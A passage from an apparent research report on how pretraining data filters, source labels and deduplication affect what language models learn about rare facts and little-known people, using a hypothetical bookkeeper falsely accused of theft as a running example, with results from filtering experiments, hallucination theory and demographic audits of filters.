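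It is uncertain how much of this happens in ordinary pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect in models with about 1 billion parameters, and it was stronger in larger ones. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples between weight updates, although general performance also dropped. They used only artificial data. Also, a model can't learn to trust a website if the pipeline has removed every sign of where the text came from.

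### Labels instead of deletion

A curator can supply the missing information by putting each page's web address in front of its text. This keeps rare facts in the corpus and lets the model learn how pages from different sites tend to differ.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) provided early evidence that such labels help. They trained models on invented biographies and found that adding junk text to the training data reduced the amount of biographical knowledge the models stored. Tagging the source of the useful text restored much of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that usefulness in that experiment depended on how often documents about a subject appeared, not on whether they were true. By that standard, an accurate page about someone who appears only once is not very useful, so a model that learned this from labels could become worse at remembering Tarrowby's Channel swim.

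In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the address of each document's site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. The model used the address as context but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they trained on plain text, because models trained only with addresses did worse on questions without them.

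A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens in this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. Ordinary training gave 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The labels also did slightly better than selecting the top 70% of documents from a larger pool with a quality classifier, which gave 56.0%. The method adds almost no work, since crawled corpora usually record the address already.

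Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, comes closest to measuring resistance to falsehoods. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with labels, but each figure comes from one training run and at most 1,000 questions, so some of the gain could be due to chance. Ordinary training on more text also reached 37.8%. None of the tests covered conflicting claims about a private person.

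The labels also had a use after training. Putting a trivia site's address before a set of common-sense questions raised the model's score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. Putting a reliable newspaper's address before questions about people might similarly improve the answers. But it could also backfire, because a model with no information about Tarrowby may invent something in the style of a newspaper.

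Gao and colleagues found that coded addresses that hid the site's name also worked, and they conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A curator may therefore not need an external rating for every site, since the model could learn some of the differences itself. But to learn that a site of machine-rewritten news is often wrong, the model would need other pages that contradict the site's stories, and such pages seldom exist for stories about little-known people.

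The unlabelled text at the end of training needs particular care, because a false page there looks the same as any other and the *LMEnt* results suggest that models learn facts readily at this stage. A curator who keeps doubtful pages could confine them to the labelled part of training and use the last 10% for pages from sites with a good record.

A model can learn very little from the label itself when a site has only a few pages. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests, definitions with a completely new tag influenced the model more than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. This result gives no sign that models distrust unfamiliar sources by default. Adding the site's address might therefore not make a model trust the swimming club's newsletter any less, but the false summary could also benefit if its site were new.

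## Experiments that filter a whole corpus

Labels keep doubtful pages in the corpus, but most pipelines delete pages instead. Researchers can test whether deletion changes what a model learns by training one model on a full corpus and another on a filtered version. Such experiments show that a filter can leave a model with almost no knowledge of a scientific topic. They also suggest that general quality filters may eventually do very large models more harm than good.

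### Removing a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a technical vocabulary list. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

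The filtered model did no better than guessing on questions about the target topic when it had to rate each possible answer separately. Its scores on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to drop. It could still answer questions about the topic if the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could supply the information the filter had removed.

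Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a similar result for medicine with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

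Deleting tokens could work well for false statements, because a page with one false sentence may otherwise be accurate. A curator could delete the sentence that calls Joan Tarrowby a thief and keep the rest of the summary, but would first have to know that the sentence was false.

### Why falsehoods are harder to find than topics

A page about medicine uses medical words whether or not its claims are true, so Rathi and Radford's document classifier did well on web pages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.94 out of a possible 1. The labels the classifier had to match came from a language model, which can also recognise a topic fairly reliably. The true and false accounts of Tarrowby's trial, however, share nearly all their vocabulary and differ only in who did what.

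Language models have done much worse at judging whether text is wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected documents from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Three people checked 322 of them for false facts, broken logic and misuse of programming tools. Their agreement with one another was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts.

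These agreement scores are not directly comparable with an F1 score, and many of the errors were in code. But 41.8% of the prose documents stated a fabricated fact. One was an ordinary-looking baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. A reader who knows baseball can catch that mistake, but nobody can tell from general knowledge whether Tarrowby was the witness or the thief.

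Mistakes also matter less when filtering by topic. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, because losing some harmless biology mattered less to them than missing a dangerous document. A curator who treated Tarrowby as a topic could drop every page that names her. That would remove the theft claim, but also the newspaper's accurate report and the record of her Channel swim.

Missed pages also matter more when filtering out false claims about people than when filtering out a scientific field. Knowledge of a field is spread across thousands of documents, so a model can still learn little about it if the filter misses a few. A false claim about a private person may be on a single page, and a filter that misses that page doesn't protect that person.

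O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic language. The claim that a particular woman stole £40,000 is precise knowledge. If a curator could find and delete every page containing the claim, a model probably wouldn't learn it.

### Does a large model need a quality filter?

General quality filters remove far more text than topic filters do. Mohri and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl. With the smallest sample, 670 million tokens, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions:

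| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| Full rule-based cleaning, as in RefinedWeb | 13% |
| Cleaning, deduplication and a quality classifier, as in *DataComp-LM* | 2.1% |

The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted text from three collections: cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts. They also trained models repeatedly on the same sample, to imitate a future in which developers have plenty of computing power but little new text.

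The smallest model did better with filtered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the unfiltered sample. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so the researchers also tried it with 100 million, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

Even text that looks worthless could help. The researchers added other web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one, and in that case it was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together, which may teach a model that they are connected.

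With larger samples, models needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results than text cleaned by rules. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extending this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake rule-based cleaning at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. The estimate is uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. It covers only rule-based cleaning because they did not repeat the comparison with a quality classifier at larger sizes.

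Filtering still helps developers with less computing power. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, chosen either at random or with a filter. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tests. The two findings are compatible because it makes sense to choose the best text when a developer can train on only part of what is available, while a developer who would otherwise repeat the same good pages many times may gain more from adding poor ones.

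### False text that looks like good text

Junk does little damage to large models, but Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks like good text to harm even them. They suggest that a large model can process junk separately from normal text, which would be harder if the two looked alike. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that a large enough network can learn several tasks without interference if the inputs for each task are clearly distinct.

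A model can easily recognize a page of shuffled words after a few tokens. It can't tell that the page is shuffled before the first token, and at that position the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. The false summary of Tarrowby's trial resembles the newspaper's report throughout, so a model has no basis for processing the two differently.

They also work out when a filter improves an answer. Their model assumes that a well-trained network gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If *p* is the share of that text with the correct answer, *t* the fraction of correct text the filter keeps and *f* the fraction of incorrect text it keeps, the probability of the correct answer after filtering is

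*p*′ = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is below 1, the filter helps only if *f* is smaller than *t*. How much it can help depends on *p*. In the Common Crawl search described earlier, documents supporting the right answer to astronomy questions far outnumbered those refuting it. There *p* is 94%, so even a perfect filter could add only 6 percentage points. With one true and one false page about Tarrowby's trial, *p* is 50%, and a perfect filter would add 50 points.

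The astronomy ratio may not hold for little-known people, because few writers cover them independently. Even if the average ratio is good, some people may have only false pages about them. If 1,000 private individuals have one page each and 50 of those pages are false, true pages outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, but 50 people have only a false page. The search was also small, and the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords.

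A quality filter can make matters worse if it prefers tidy machine-written prose. Suppose it keeps 12% of pages like the false summary and 8% of pages like the newspaper's report. Among people with one page of each kind, *p* falls from 50% to 40% overall. If the filter's decisions on the two pages are independent, each person has one of four outcomes:

| Pages left in the corpus | Share of people |
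|---|---|
| Neither | 81% |
| Only the false page | 11% |
| Only the true page | 7% |
| Both | 1% |

Most of these people disappear from the corpus. Among those who remain, more are left with only the false page than with only the true one.

The experiments could not have detected this kind of harm. The pool contains only pages collected before 2023, so it probably includes little AI-generated text, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more of it would do damage. The smallest sample was about 1/360,000 of the pool, so it would almost never have included a fact stated on only one page.

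O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then mixed these fluent but false papers into the final stage of pretraining. They hoped the errors would displace any correct knowledge, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some later tests, the false papers even raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers, which were rewritten one at a time, did not form a coherent false account. In the belief experiments described earlier, all the documents about a claim agreed. A rumour that spreads by copying is more like those documents than like the rewritten papers.

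### Recovering useful pages

If filters discard useful facts, a developer might improve a model by discarding less text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian technology company Yandex on an open model with 80 billion parameters, describes such an attempt.

The team noticed that a small model with web search answered short factual questions much better than a larger model without it, so the answers were online but the larger model had not learned them. The team searched for pages that answered its test questions and confirmed that training on them raised scores. Only 35% of these pages were in the final corpus. The team had never collected another 41%, and its filters had discarded the remaining 24%, which was about two in five of the useful pages it had collected.

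The team doubled the size of its raw collection and rebuilt the filters. It used a large language model to label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had similar overall accuracy but ranked documents differently. Adding the pages that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent improvements, which meant the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

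Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 hours of GPU time, so the team built a cascade. Filters that need little compute first remove clearly irrelevant pages, and the larger classifier runs only on the roughly 5% that remain. The cascade keeps about 95% of relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute.

To measure the effect of the new corpus, the team trained models on 2 trillion tokens each. The new data raised the score on a difficult set of factual questions from 51.2% to 56.1%. Changes to the architecture and training settings added 3.9 points. The team credits most of the final model's factual gains to collecting and keeping more useful pages and to rewriting those pages in different forms. The comparison does not measure these two changes separately, and the new corpus also had other improvements.

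Adding factual pages alone to a much larger corpus had not produced the expected gains. The team thinks each fact had become too small a part of the corpus, so it had a language model reword about 30% of the factual web pages or turn them into questions and answers. If the false summary of Tarrowby's trial passed the cascade, this step could turn one false page into several varied ones.

The team could exclude repealed laws and remove incorrect references from its legal data because official texts were available to check them against. Curators have no comparable source for most statements about private people.

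The 95% figure may also mean little for people like Tarrowby. The team built one of its two main factual tests partly from encyclopedia articles that often appear in search results, to avoid giving obscure facts too much weight. The team expects the finished system to search the web for rare facts. A filter tuned for such tests might reasonably treat a swimming-club newsletter as irrelevant.

### Traces of the filter in the finished model

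The choice of filter also recognisably affects what a model writes. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small classifier to identify which public corpus a text came from. Although C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl and use similar rules, the classifier distinguished among the three with 74.8% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% at telling C4 from FineWeb, while the classifier scored about 87%.

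Mansour and Heckel then collected text from three models, each trained on a different corpus: RefinedWeb, *DataComp-LM*'s final selection or the educational part of FineWeb. They generated each text from a single token, so the prompt carried little information about the corpus. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right corpus, almost the same as the 89.76% it matched for texts from the corpora themselves.

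Some of the differences are superficial, such as the blank lines that *DataComp-LM*'s text extractor often puts between sentences. But when the researchers removed the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier could still tell them apart 72% of the time, because the vocabulary and subject matter also differed. Corpora filtered with quality classifiers contained much less advertising, and the educational part of FineWeb had far more science.

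A curator's choices therefore affect a finished model's style and range of subjects, even when two pipelines follow nearly the same steps. Mansour and Heckel did not check whether the generated statements were true. Their method can roughly estimate how much of a model's training text came from broad sources such as books or code, but it can't show whether that text included one false page about Tarrowby.

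### The missing test

None of these experiments measured whether filtering makes a model more accurate about named individuals. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted general text, and the two topic-removal studies tested models on science and medicine. Yandex's factual tests include some questions about people, but Yandex doesn't report a separate score for them.

The closest experiment is a small side test in the Yandex report, on questions about the ages of famous writers. After training on synthetic answers that always included dates, the model sometimes gave a birth year when asked how old a dead writer had been. Rewording the training answers fixed this in the examples the team tried. The error came from the answer format the model had learned, though, rather than from incorrect dates.

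Researchers have good reason not to plant false accusations against real people in a training corpus. Tian and Rizoiu, for example, state that none of the false claims they wrote refers to a real person. Researchers could instead invent people, write a true local news report and a false machine-style summary about each one, and add both to a raw crawl. They would then run the crawl through several filtering pipelines, train a model on each result, and compare the probabilities each model gives to the true and false versions.

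Each pipeline would need about 1,560 people with at least one surviving page for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of people for whom the model favours the truth. At the survival rates in the table above, that means starting with about 8,200 people. The 16,400 extra pages would add a negligible amount to a web crawl, and most of the cost would be training the models.

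## True but unusual facts: what theory and audits say filters destroy

None of the experiments that filtered a pretraining corpus measured accuracy about named individuals. The best guides to how filters harm little-known people are therefore probability theory and audits, which count what a filter removes without training a model. Every curator must decide whether to believe a usually reliable source when it reports something unlikely, and the theory begins with that problem.

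### Unlikely claims from reliable sources

Suppose a claim is true of one person in a thousand, and a source that is right 99% of the time makes this claim about someone. The probability that the claim is true given the report depends heavily on what the source writes when it is wrong.

In a simple example, the source writes about 100,000 people. The claim is true of 100 of them, and the source correctly makes it about 99. It also makes mistakes about 999 of the other 99,900. If every mistake is this same claim, the source makes it about 1,098 people and is right about 99, so the posterior is 9%. If the mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 different false claims, the source wrongly makes this one about only one person. It is then right in 99 cases out of 100, so the posterior is 99%.

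In general, if *π* is the prior, *a* the source's accuracy and *c* the share of its errors that take the form of this claim, the posterior is

*P* = *πa* / (*πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *a*)*c*).

With the numbers above, the claim is more likely true than false if fewer than about one in ten errors take this form.

A 58-year-old bookkeeper is unlikely to have swum the Channel, so Joan Tarrowby's swim might get a prior of 0.01%. But most of a newsletter editor's mistakes are misspelt names and wrong dates, and perhaps one in 1,000 would credit a member with a Channel swim. If the newsletter that reported her swim is 99% accurate, the probability that she did it rises to 91%.

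The theft claim is different. Suppose a quarter of the people named in trial reports are defendants, and a rewriting program gets people's roles right 90% of the time but turns a witness or lawyer into the defendant whenever it gets their role wrong. When the program names someone as the thief, there is a 75% chance that the person was the defendant.

A plausibility filter estimates how likely each claim is, for instance with a language model, and deletes those with a low prior. In this example it would rate the theft 2,500 times as plausible as the swim, even though the swim is more likely to be true given the sources. The filter uses only *π*, and most of the information it lacks is in *c*.

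### Do machine errors cluster?

*c* is probably high for machine-written accusations. A language model tends to produce likely continuations, and the person named in a story about a trial is often the defendant. People also write far more about crimes than about giving evidence, which probably biases a model's guesses towards the sensational version. Many sites use the same few models, so two sites that rewrite the same report can make the same mistake without copying each other.

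There is little direct evidence on whether models repeat the same mistakes, and it is mixed. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat a model as confident in an answer if it would probably give the same one when asked again. By that definition, a model's confident mistakes recur. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

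Errors probably scatter when a question has many possible answers, such as a birthday, with 364 wrong values, and cluster when it has few, such as a person's role in a trial. Nobody appears to have measured how often different models make the same false accusation against the same person. A simple test would have several models summarise the same 1,000 court reports and count how often they make the same mistake about who did what.

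If accusations do cluster, a curator should be more suspicious of a claim that someone committed a crime than of a much stranger claim that errors would rarely produce. A plausibility filter does roughly the opposite, since it is more likely to remove the stranger claim.

### Requiring two sources

Journalists often want a second source for a surprising claim, and a curator could apply the same rule to a corpus. In the worst case above, where every error takes the form of the claim, one report gives a posterior of 9%. A second, independent report from an equally accurate source raises it to 91%.

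The benefit shrinks quickly if the second source may simply repeat the first:

| Chance that the second source repeats the first | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Paraphrases, and sites that use the same model, can make one source look like many.

Independent reports are especially valuable for unusual facts. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses how a less plausible report can deserve more confidence than a more plausible one when several independent witnesses agree. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the truth and otherwise guesses at random among equally likely answers. With two possible answers, one report is right 75% of the time and two matching reports are right 90% of the time. With 100 possible answers, one report is right only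 about 50% of the time, but two matching reports are right 99% of the time, because two witnesses who guess will seldom pick the same answer.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. In a reply to Bovens and three co-authors, Olsson agreed that they had improved the probability model but rejected their defence of an earlier philosopher's account of corroboration. For a curator, agreement is strong evidence only when errors are unlikely to match.

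A rule that deletes every claim with only one source would badly harm private people. It would remove the newsletter's record of Tarrowby's swim and the newspaper's report of the trial, each the only true account of its subject. The machine paraphrases of the theft story would pass, because they would count as separate sources unless the curator had linked them. Applying the rule only to accusations would keep the newsletter's record, but it would still delete the newspaper's report, which clears Tarrowby but accuses the treasurer.

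A second source is therefore a better reason to give a claim more weight than its absence is to delete one.

### Facts that appear only once

Deleting true pages may also affect what a model invents. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied base models, which have finished pretraining but not fine-tuning. They proved that even with an error-free corpus, such a model will invent false statements at a rate related to the share of facts that appear only once. The argument has three steps:

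1. Estimate what the corpus is missing. Shuffle the documents and look at the last one. Its fact is new compared with all the others only if it appears once in the whole corpus. The share of documents with a once-seen fact therefore estimates the chance that one more document would contain a fact the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
2. Assume that the model is calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text it learns from. If 20% of new documents would state an unseen fact, the model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen.
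3. Assume that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. For every correct birthday there are 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of training examples that answer a question the corpus answers only once, *E* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* the number of training examples and *δ* a measure of miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

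error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must get at least 18% of answers wrong. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 8% because the third term is larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*, so the minimum can't be much higher in general.

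This formula applies better to questions like "When was she born?" than to questions like "Was she convicted?" A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so 2/*E* equals 2 and the formula gives no guarantee. A separate theorem covers questions with few choices, but it does not depend on how many facts appear once. The theory therefore supports concern about invented details in general more strongly than concern about invented convictions.

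Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts of a kind that usually appears more than once in its training data, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. They give public meeting notes as an example of text full of unremarkable facts that no other page mentions, and club newsletters are similar. Collecting more pages may not reduce the share of such facts, because in many large collections the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

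### What the proof assumes

The original proof assumes that documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, that each states at most one fact, and that every fact is true. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, and its strongest version requires every unseen statement to have the same expected probability. The assumption about false statements often holds, since every birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, but real web pages violate the others. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the corpus to make models err more often. Patterns among facts can reduce errors, because a model can use the year a man left school to estimate his year of birth to within a year or two.

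Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, needed fewer assumptions. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and show that in this framework a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. They also show that a larger corpus alone cannot eliminate such a model's false statements. One of the earlier bounds had left open the possibility that it could.

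They point out that the framework does not define truth independently of its source. Anything the source of the corpus can contain is a "fact", and anything else is a hallucination. If the site that published the false summary is part of the source, a model that repeats the theft story has not hallucinated by this definition. The theory covers only the errors a model makes up, so a curator has to consider errors learned from false pages separately.

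A model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would not be calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Developers can fine-tune a model to abstain more often, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

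They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

### Can strict filtering increase invention?

The theory suggests that a filter could make a model invent more facts. If two pages state a fact and a filter deletes one of them, the fact is left with a single appearance, and the share of facts that appear only once may rise.

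A small example shows how large the effect could be. A corpus has 2,000 pages, each containing one fact. 100 facts appear on ten pages each, 400 on two and 200 on only one. A curator then keeps some of the pages at random.

| Pages kept | Share of remaining pages whose fact appears once |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 30% |
| One in ten | 65% |
| One in fifty | 91% |

Under the proof's assumptions, a calibrated base model trained on half the pages would invent facts roughly three times as often as one trained on all of them.

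However, real filters don't delete at random. If a filter removed every fact that appears on only one or two pages and kept the 100 well-known ones, the share of once-seen facts would fall to zero. The model might then invent very little when it generates text freely. But users would still ask about the people whose pages the filter removed, whereas the proof assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. A model can therefore have a low rate of invention overall but a high rate for obscure people.

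A very strict filter also leaves few facts on just one page, because it removes most of them completely. The full pipeline that Mohri and colleagues tested kept 2.1% of tokens. If a filter kept pages at random at that rate, then of 10,000 facts on two pages each, about 9,580 would disappear, 410 would remain on one page and four on both. For most of the people concerned, the model would have no page to learn from, and its answers to users would depend on whether it had learned to abstain.

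Deduplication can also reduce two pages to one, but the theory is harder to apply here because a second copy of the newsletter is not an independent sample. The copy makes the corpus look more complete than it is, so removing it corrects the estimate of completeness without losing any facts. Separately, the copy might help the model remember the swim.

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the closest experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four larger models on samples from 10,000 invented biographies, varying how often each biography appeared so that the share seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained with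 a smaller share of biographies seen only once learned faster and invented less.

In one small model, deliberately repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about certain facts and so less calibrated, as the theory would suggest. In two GPT-2 models, however, which are closer in design to current chatbots, early repetition reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any model.

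These experiments support the link between once-seen facts and invention, but the researchers did not filter a corpus. They chose the repeated biographies at random, and suspect that repeating the once-seen ones would work better. No one has tested that on real web pages, where a curator would also risk repeating a once-seen falsehood.

*SynthSentry* (2026) reports a very small test of pruning. It added eight facts about invented entities to a corpus of 37 chunks, about 70% of them contaminated with synthetic text, then removed the most suspicious chunks first. Removing up to 60% of the chunks did not change how many facts the model recalled. Recall fell once pruning went beyond the contaminated share and started to remove genuine text. The contamination had not reduced recall before pruning, so the test could show harm from filtering but no benefit.

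Deleting pages could harm the people they describe if the model then generates false claims about them. In the earlier example, the AI-text filter removed about nine accurate pages about people for every false claim. Suppose each of these ten pages was the only one about its subject, and the model would have repeated its contents. Without the filter, the model would repeat a false claim about one of the ten people. With the filter, it would have no information about any of them and could generate false claims about all ten. By this rough calculation, the filter does more harm than good if the model generates a damaging false claim about more than 10% of the people it has no information about. A well-trained model that usually abstains should stay far below that rate, but a base model might not.

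### Filtering by a model's own confidence

A curator could keep only the statements that a model rates as true, without checking outside sources. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that this can work surprisingly well in fine-tuning. The researchers prompted three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They then fine-tuned each model on either text from Wikipedia or text it had written itself. One filter kept claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe on the model's internal activity to keep claims that the model appeared to represent as true.

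For biographies by one of the models, Mistral, the results were:

| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own, random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, selected by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

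Fine-tuning on claims that a probe found the model already treated as true gave the most accurate answers, although those claims were less accurate than the ones checked against Wikipedia. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts trains a model to make statements about things it has not learned. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was generally largest for subjects that appeared least often in a large public web corpus.

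After fine-tuning, the model also made far fewer claims. In an average biography, supported claims fell from roughly 19 to about 8 and unsupported ones from roughly 44 to about 2.5, and the model refused nearly a third of requests. Random selection achieved much of the improvement, so some of it came from shorter answers.

This only weakly supports using the same filter on a pretraining corpus, which gives a model most of its knowledge. If a curator kept only statements that an existing model classified as true, the next model could learn few facts that the old one lacked. In an extreme case from the same experiment, the probe for Llama 2 rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. Everyone in that test had a Wikipedia page, so claims about a bookkeeper known from one newsletter would probably fare no better.

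A model's confidence also separates true statements from false ones less well than good calibration suggests. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues describe this difference using AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and one set for biographies ranged from 0.68 to 0.72.

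In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 would be correct, and 390 of those would be discarded. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The simulation concerned a model's own answers, and statements on web pages could be easier or harder to judge. But a model has the least reason to be confident about rare facts, so they would probably make up a large part of the loss.

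### Who disappears from a filtered corpus

Audits show that filters remove some people's text more than others'. In an early example, *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues studied filters for English text using people's descriptions of themselves on their websites. Stranisci and Hardmeier write in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026) that this work showed how language filters can exclude people who use non-standard varieties of English.

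Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They matched the names of people in the documents to Wikidata and found an average of 128,000 mentions per sample. They then applied seven filters, five aimed at toxic language and two at low quality. The table shows four of these filters. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

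| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

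The quality filters removed far more mentions of people than the toxicity filters did, so a developer who audited only the toxicity filters would miss most of the removals. The quality filters also affected men more than women, and they were poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. The stricter quality filter removed about 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

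Word lists can remove harmless biographical details. The phrase "married to" was among the five most common matches for one list of hateful language. Among Western women, the toxicity filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation was not among the most common in the unfiltered samples. The filters may be working as intended here and still make it harder for a model to learn accurate facts about these women.

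In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. To check whether the deletions were justified, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by the filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by the guardrails. One sentence they would have kept compared a film character to the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

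The 88.5% is not a general false positive rate for filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the difficult cases. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of sentences. Still, the result is good evidence that these filters' flags often don't match a reader's judgement.

The audit also found large differences between groups. A word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rate was 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. The three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans more often. The list of hateful terms, however, flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%).

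These percentages can mislead because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. Filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 77 of them because of the word list, and 200 about the second, 97 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 48.5% of those about the second, but it flags a smaller share of all sentences about the first group (0.77% against 0.97%). Filters may well disadvantage transgender people, as the researchers conclude, but measuring how much more text about them a pipeline deletes would require rates for all sentences.

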